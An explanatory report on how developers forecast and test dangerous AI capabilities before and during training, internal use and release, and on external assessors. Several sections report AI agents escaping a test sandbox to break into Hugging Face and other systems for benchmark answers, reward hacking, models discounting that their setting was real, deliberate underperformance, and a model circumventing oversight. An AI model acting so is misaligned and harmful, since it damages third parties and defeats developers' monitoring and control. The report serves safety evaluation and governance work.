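Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and the model gets partial credit on each one. If it raises the probability of the right word from 1 to 2 per cent, the loss falls, even though the model would still almost always pick a wrong word. Most task scores give no credit for such progress. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct steps. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.7, it will solve 0.7²⁰ of the problems, or less than 0.1 per cent. At 0.8 it will solve about 1 per cent, at 0.9 about 12 per cent and at 0.95 about 36 per cent. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability on the whole task. On a test of 100 problems, the model would solve about zero at 0.7 and about one at 0.8, which gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from.

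An average can also hide differences between models. Earlier work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same pretraining data. These findings can both be true, and a forecast of task scores from loss is more reliable when the small and large runs share their data.

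Task scores often do not follow a usable trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them, or 39 per cent, performance improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a trend. The set-up also mattered, as on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, where one research group's models improved regularly while another's did not.

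The 39 per cent comes from one collection of models and one kind of curve, so it is not a general success rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more regular behaviour. When the researchers kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, a small neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve.

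To choose between two sets of training data, developers only need to know which will produce the better model, not its exact score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small runs predict this. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at the largest. Models with 150 million parameters, which take roughly 2 per cent of the compute of the largest, correctly predicted the better collection for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

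Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several sizes, and none beat ranking the models at one size for the same compute. Recording the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, improved predictions on several benchmarks. With this measure, small runs predicted more than 80 per cent of the pairs on five benchmarks with 0.01 per cent of the compute. These are good results for choosing data, but safety testers need to know whether a model will reach a particular level of capability, which they can't learn from a correct ranking. The largest models in the study were also far smaller than frontier models.

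A more direct remedy for near-zero scores is to make the test easier by a known amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did this by giving models part of the solution to each problem. It tested Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without hints, the Delphi models scored about zero until their training compute reached 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of a worked solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7 per cent.

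The researchers then fitted one formula to all the scores. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of the compute and H is the amount of help. A model with a tenth of the compute needs β₁/β₂ more help to reach the same score. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a model that gets no help. In their most accurate version, a second model that had seen the solution helped to choose each word. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9 per cent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

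Safety teams could use such a method to anticipate a dangerous ability. However, the hints came from worked solutions or a stronger model, and a developer may have neither for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The researchers also did not test the method on long tasks with tools, though they expect it to help there.

### Testing checkpoints during the run

Once the large run has started, testers no longer have to rely only on a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how well the model predicts scientific or technical text during training, since this can show growing knowledge before ordinary benchmarks are informative. Testers can also start with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first scores approach a concerning level.

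A partial checkpoint differs from a smaller model that has finished training. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and much of that reduction may still be to come when they save the checkpoint. Magnusson and colleagues therefore fitted their compute-to-loss formula only to completed runs. But they found partial checkpoints as useful for ranking sets of training data as finished models that had used the same compute.

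Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests several checkpoints of each new model for dangerous abilities. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, lists multiple checkpoints with normal safety training, multiple helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. No checkpoint was best at everything; some did better on tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. As a precaution, Anthropic counted the scores achieved by any of them in its final assessment.

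Taking the best score from several checkpoints tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose five checkpoints have the same true success rate of 40 per cent, and chance typically shifts each measured score by 5 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 46 per cent. Overstating the danger is the safer mistake at this stage, but testers should not compare that figure with a single score from an older model. The comparison is fair only if both models had the same number of tries.

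### Removing the refusals

A developer can make a helpful-only model by leaving out the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, or by undoing its effect. Testing both this model and the fully trained version lets the developer measure ability separately from refusal. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a simulated influence campaign in July 2026, the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused.

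Even a helpful-only model can underperform. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same weights, explains that refusals tended to lower scores in expert trials and some automated biology tests. The company therefore took several of those scores from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which still occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions. The experts also found errors of scale, guessed figures and overconfident plans, which the card says may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

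A model might also score low deliberately. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that Anthropic used a model to look for deliberate underperformance or refusals in 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a helpful-only one. The commentary objects that this check relies on a model revealing its intention in its written reasoning, which a more capable model might not do. The check could find obvious cases, but finding none would be weaker evidence that there were none.

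### Getting the model to show its full ability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in an ordinary test and what it could do with more effort from the testers. Part of it comes from post-training, which an early checkpoint has not yet had. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities and left large differences between models with similar training compute. The rest comes from the tools, scaffold and compute that a model gets for each task.

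*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute on the effect of compute. The institute tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. It gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised their earlier work when it grew too long and let them submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gains.

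| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain from more tokens (points) | Gain from repeated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
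| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they should not be added together. Most of the gains from repeated answers depend on someone being able to recognise a correct one, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each was correct and 9.3 when it did not. The higher figure may be the better guide for hacking, since a hacker can often see whether a break-in has worked, but it may be less suitable for laboratory work, where someone following a protocol might wait weeks to find out.

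Scores did not always level off, even at the larger token limits. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving noticeably at 50 million tokens. If scores are still rising when the test stops, the testers have measured only what the model can do within that budget.

The scaffold can matter even more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models, each with three scaffolds, on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold scored 28 points more than the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and the gap was 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so not all of the difference came from how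 the scaffolds organised the work.

The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Of the three Claude models, the most capable gained most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Earlier work that Starace cites found a similar gap on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions.

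OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing at the highest settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that has almost no safety refusals. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning the model, because outsiders will be able to. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

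### Comparing the score with a threshold

The thresholds in safety frameworks usually describe an ability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. No benchmark measures that directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to get closer to measuring it. Testers can compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. They can check whether the new model removes a bottleneck, for example by guiding novices through laboratory work they could not otherwise complete. Or they can simulate much of the threat and measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

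The format of a test can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which two OpenAI models, o1 and the newer o3, both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 44 per cent. A tester who used only the easier version, which may have been near its ceiling, would have missed the improvement.

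Developers can allow for such uncertainty by setting two thresholds. For a long virology task, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling out the ability that requires its ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80 per cent as evidence that the model had it. Scores in between required more tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 per cent on one version of the task and 90 per cent on another. Anthropic described the first score as at the threshold, although it was just below. This seems right, as the company's previous model had scored 84.5 per cent on the same version, and such a small difference could easily be chance.

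Google sets an early-warning line below the capability threshold. According to an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the line for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the threshold. This kind of warning gives a developer time to prepare safeguards before they become essential.

The distance between such a line and the threshold is a safety margin. To set one for an early checkpoint, testers need to estimate how much its score will rise with further training and better elicitation. In an invented example, a checkpoint solves 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, the threshold is 60 per cent, and further training and better elicitation have together added between 10 and 25 points on past models. The finished system could then score between 50 and 65 per cent, so the checkpoint's result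 does not rule out the system reaching the threshold. On this evidence, only a checkpoint score below 35 per cent would rule that out.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If the test had 100 tasks, chance alone could move the measured score by up to 10 points in either direction, so a careful tester would want a wider margin or more tasks.

Critics can object that any such margin is guesswork, because nobody knows what the next training run or scaffold will add. The usual reply is that testers can estimate it from past models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, used the progress of earlier models to make separate forecasts for light and heavy elicitation. For January 2026, it predicted scores of 54 and 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a gap of 33 points. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it predicted 55 and 66 per cent, a gap of 11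 points. A single margin for every test would therefore be too small for some and too large for others.

Past models give the reply only limited support. Suppose the range of 10 to 25 points came from eight past models, and the new model is one more of the same kind. Each of the nine is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that the new model will gain more than 25 points is one in nine, or about 11 per cent. The real chance may be higher, because the new model may not be of the same kind. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token limits, where they solved harder tasks. Outsiders also have little information for checking a margin. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three leading models from spring 2025 and found that none gave full details of elicitation. An estimated margin is still better than none, but a developer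 should widen it when a model can use tools or compute in ways that its predecessors could not.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to a threshold in Anthropic's policy, the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. In one test of AI research skills, the model had to speed up low-level code for computer chips. With an experimental scaffold it made the code 427 times faster, well past the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold the speed-up was less than half as large, so whether the model passed depended on the scaffold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the policy threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests. But Anthropic called the margin unclear, and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required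 if the model had crossed the threshold.

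## Keeping tests of unfinished models safe and deciding on internal use

The steps testers take to bring out a model's full ability can make the version they test more dangerous than the product. An unfinished model may have nearly all the ability of the finished one before its safety training is complete, and testers will often have switched off the classifiers that would block harmful actions in the product.

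The evaluation organisation METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers should not assume an unreleased model is safe. It warned that staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and a thief could steal its weights even if nobody was using them. METR wanted tests for dangerous abilities to start much earlier, with forecasts before training began. A serious incident in the summer of 2026 supported METR's argument.

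### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The models under test were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out its production classifiers to measure their maximum ability (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to obtain the benchmark's solutions. The breach resulted from extreme persistence on a narrow task, and OpenAI found no sign of any wider aim.

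OpenAI published a technical report on the damage in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also accessed credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside Hugging Face, they reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

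The research prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. A gate just before release would not have applied to it, because it was never going to be released.

Detection was slow at OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents, but the people on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems began on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions at Hugging Face over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. OpenAI noticed the activity separately, but Hugging Face had already begun containment when OpenAI made contact.

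OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the on-call staff had a harder job than it seems in hindsight. People expect suspicious activity when a test asks a model to hack, so a real breach can look like part of the test.

Training may have contributed too. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some earned a reward after succeeding by unintended means.

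Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents between late July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In Meta's case, a model under development hacked a third party's system, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website. The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

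Anthropic's cases suggest that a model may behave worse than normal when it thinks it is in a test, whereas testers usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic's models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Telling a model that nothing it touches is real is therefore a poor safeguard and may remove an existing one.

### Before a capability test

Testers have to build containment before they know how capable the model is, because the test is meant to measure that. They therefore need to design the containment for the most capable model that forecasts and earlier checkpoints don't rule out, including a margin for abilities that better elicitation could reveal.

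After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared workloads one at a time. It now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model, and network controls designed to prevent a single compromised component from opening a path to the internet. It is also building automated attacks to test these boundaries continuously. The strictest requirements apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

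OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest activities, and it missed some other runs with tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Simple detectors check every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it monitors.

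The rule for responding to an alert is the more important change. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue rather than a reason to stop it, provided that the system gave the alert its highest priority.

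The rule still leaves time for damage. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after the system flags the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses it. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, agents could take several hundred actions in that hour. Neither limit covers activity that the detectors miss.

### Before training continues

Capability results can also require a developer to stop training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches one, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also reduce the risks sufficiently while development continues.

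OpenAI had to apply the rule to Astra before it was sure of the result. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. An early checkpoint's failure at a task is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, so it is right to treat an unresolved result as a possible crossing of the threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

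In practice this meant stopping the riskiest work and continuing the rest. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI paused its largest planned run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study its models' behavior and test its safeguards. Many other Astra workloads waited for a move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

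A selective slowdown is less than "halt" suggests, but there is a case for it, since a developer uses small runs to get evidence about the large one. It is harder to judge whether the pause ended at the right time. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search for a published standard for resuming work. The search found little beyond the circular phrase "reduced to an acceptable level", except on protecting weights from theft. Alaga and Schuett propose requiring stronger evidence to restart work than to continue it without a pause. That makes sense after an incident, because the developer has just learned that its earlier evidence was misleading, but the proposal does not define what evidence would be enough for each ability.

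The safety cases that OpenAI proposed for frontier reinforcement learning in September 2026 could supply some of the missing structure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

Such an argument might contain claims like the ones OpenAI wants outsiders to check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one set of these, which says that training did not give models an incentive for subversion (working covertly against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

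The claims support one another. The second depends on the fourth, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model could hide its plans. The first would have been hard to defend in July, when OpenAI was finding that its own training rewarded unintended methods.

Unlike a safety case for a finished product, one for training also has to cover a model that does not exist yet, using evidence from earlier checkpoints or smaller runs. A careful developer would therefore state the level of ability at which that evidence stops applying, and make the case again when a checkpoint reaches that level.

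### Before staff use the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats internal deployment as a separate decision from release. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. Employees are fewer than customers and the company knows them better, so the framework focuses on what the model might do with its access. OpenAI's legal obligations appear narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, covers internal use only in some cases, and then only for risks from a model circumventing oversight.

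OpenAI's handling of the long-running model it withdrew from its staff shows what the company has accepted as enough to resume internal use. Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Staff regained limited access, and several weeks later the company had seen no serious circumvention.

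This was a sensible but narrow check on a repair. The replays and the new tests were both based on failures that OpenAI already knew about. They could show that those failures had become less likely, but the model had originally reached OpenAI's staff because it failed in ways that nobody had thought to test. The limited access and the monitor were therefore at least as important as the replay results.

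Delaying a public release does not reduce these risks unless the developer delays internal use as well. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this point about models that companies withheld from the public but used internally. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. That rule is simple to check, but it would give companies a reason to release a model early so they could start using it.

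### A minimum waiting period

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum test period instead. When a developer saves a checkpoint, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. For the next X days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer can't test one model and deploy another, because different weights would give a different hash. Legislators would initially set X at 10 days and might raise it to 90, because the problems of more capable models can take longer to appear, especially in long tasks, in models with memory and in large groups of agents.

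Any such rule gives developers reasons to avoid it, and Wang designed much of the proposal with those reasons in mind. If the wait also blocked further training, developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking training would also cause an overhang, in which research methods improve during the wait and the next model makes a larger jump. Wang therefore lets developers keep training the model while testers examine the saved checkpoint.

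A developer might also claim that its new model is not capable enough to need a wait. Under the proposal, a whole model family becomes subject to the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum level of ability would be exempt. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption would face a penalty, which Wang leaves undecided, but the penalty only works if someone discovers the model's true ability. A developer could get a low score by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, so the auditor would need to check that effort too.

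The last loophole is an emergency in which a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained one that could counter it. The auditor could release only that named checkpoint early, and only for that incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

How much testers would learn during the wait depends on the kind of failure. If each test task takes a week and the developer runs 1,000 copies at once, the testers can finish within the 10 days. If no copy fails, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But if a failure appears only after a month of accumulated memory, running more copies would not reveal it in 10 days. Wang's reason for lengthening the wait is therefore a good one, even though AI testers, unlike hardware makers, can copy the test object for free.

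Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a longer wait for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) report that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

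The forecast depends on one model of a very uncertain process. If it is roughly right, the company would lose little research by waiting, which weakens the case for the wait as a way to slow progress but makes it easier to justify as a test period.

### Assessors inside the company

All these gates rely on evidence that the developer produces and mostly keeps to itself. Outside testers have usually had brief access to a nearly finished model through an external interface. They could study its answers, but not the monitoring and containment that failed in July.

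*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR made the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. That team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

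Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of agents, the limits on what agents can access, and the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious concerns to the company's board. Evaluators will also see trade secrets, may uncover legal problems and will take up employees' time. Proposed remedies for these drawbacks include vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator may work for a competitor. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings just because it dislikes them.

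OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms in that announcement with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
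| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a test of the monitors is also planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

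OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because an internal-only model was the main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but not the public.

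Evaluators with more access may still be unable to publish their evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on those points, though they know where the evidence is missing.

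Companies have also promised the US government that they will work with independent auditors or evaluators, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

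## Testing the system that is about to ship

After a developer lets its staff use a model, the next gate is public release. The developer now tests the release candidate, which can be identical to the product. Even so, several companies have published results from one version of a model and released another. The tested version was sometimes weaker than the product and sometimes stronger.

### A checklist for the configuration

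Testers can compare the test object with the product one part at a time. The table lists the six parts of a configuration and the symptoms that suggest a mismatch.

| Part | What has to match | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact checkpoint, including any compression | Scores or style differ on the same prompts with everything else fixed |
| System prompt | The full text, for each product that uses the model | Tone, refusals and the handling of sensitive topics change, often with little effect on maths or coding scores |
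| Tools | The same tools, permissions and scaffold | The model writes commands that the scaffold cannot read, or calls tools that are missing |
| Compute per answer | Time, token limit and number of parallel attempts | The gap is widest on hard problems and narrows when testers raise the limits |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, classifiers, access limits and monitoring, at their production settings | The refusal rate differs, or some answers come from another model |
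| Serving software | The same code and number format | Answers time out or break off, or quality varies between companies that run the same weights |

The symptoms overlap, so testers also need a way to find the cause. One method is to send the same prompts to both systems and compare the probabilities they assign to the first token of the answer. If the weights, system prompt and serving software all match, the probabilities should agree except for small rounding differences. If they don't, testers can swap one part at a time until they do.

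The system prompt matters most when a developer has used it to fix a problem with the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and planned to work on the problem in training for later models. A good test result on claude.ai therefore doesn't show that the same model will do as well in another company's app with a different system prompt.

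Extra compute can raise a model's score above a threshold without any change to its weights. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more compute in parallel for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about Pro, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could change the risk. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 improved on its predecessor by about 1 point and Pro by about 8. On questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, Pro scored 81.7 per cent, just above the expert baseline of 80, while GPT-5.5 scored below it.

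Safeguards can distort a capability score without any visible refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because classifiers screened every prompt. The system refused some flagged prompts and passed others to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80 per cent of the prompts in a test, whether or not they are flagged, but the classifiers divert a fifth of them to Opus 4.8, which solves 40 per cent of those. The measured score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72 per cent. This is a fair measure of what a customer gets, but it understates what Fable 5 can do without the classifiers.

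Some gaps come from the test rather than the configuration. In April 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as a sentence instead of a bare letter. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the change raised Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the company's index, but Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50. Testers should therefore rule out a grading problem before attributing a gap to the model.

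Outside testers can fill in the checklist only if the developer gives them the details. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of disclosure. At the minimal level, testers get the system prompt and a description of the tools and permissions. The next level adds settings such as how the software picks each token, and the fullest adds the design of the scaffold. More detail makes the test more accurate but does more damage if it leaks. A hash, as in Wang's proposal for a waiting period, could prove that the weights match, but the other five parts would need a record of their own.

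### o1 and its earlier checkpoint

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024. Its system card puzzled readers because o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, which had been public since September. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint for dangerous capabilities, and that this checkpoint did not follow instructions as well as the released model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Roon on why OpenAI did not repeat the tests. Roon said that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to showcase its ability.

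Mowshowitz objects that testing a weaker checkpoint than the model being released defeats the purpose of the tests. A developer needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities to call it safe, but a capability test gives only a lower bound, even when it uses the right model. Using a weaker checkpoint makes that bound even less informative. Mowshowitz did not expect o1 to reach the High threshold, but thought the same mistakes could allow a future model with High capability to be rated Medium.

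Applying a checkpoint's results to the released version can be reasonable if the checkpoint scored far enough below the threshold. Roon said that the released version should be better than the checkpoint, but gave no figure for the difference.

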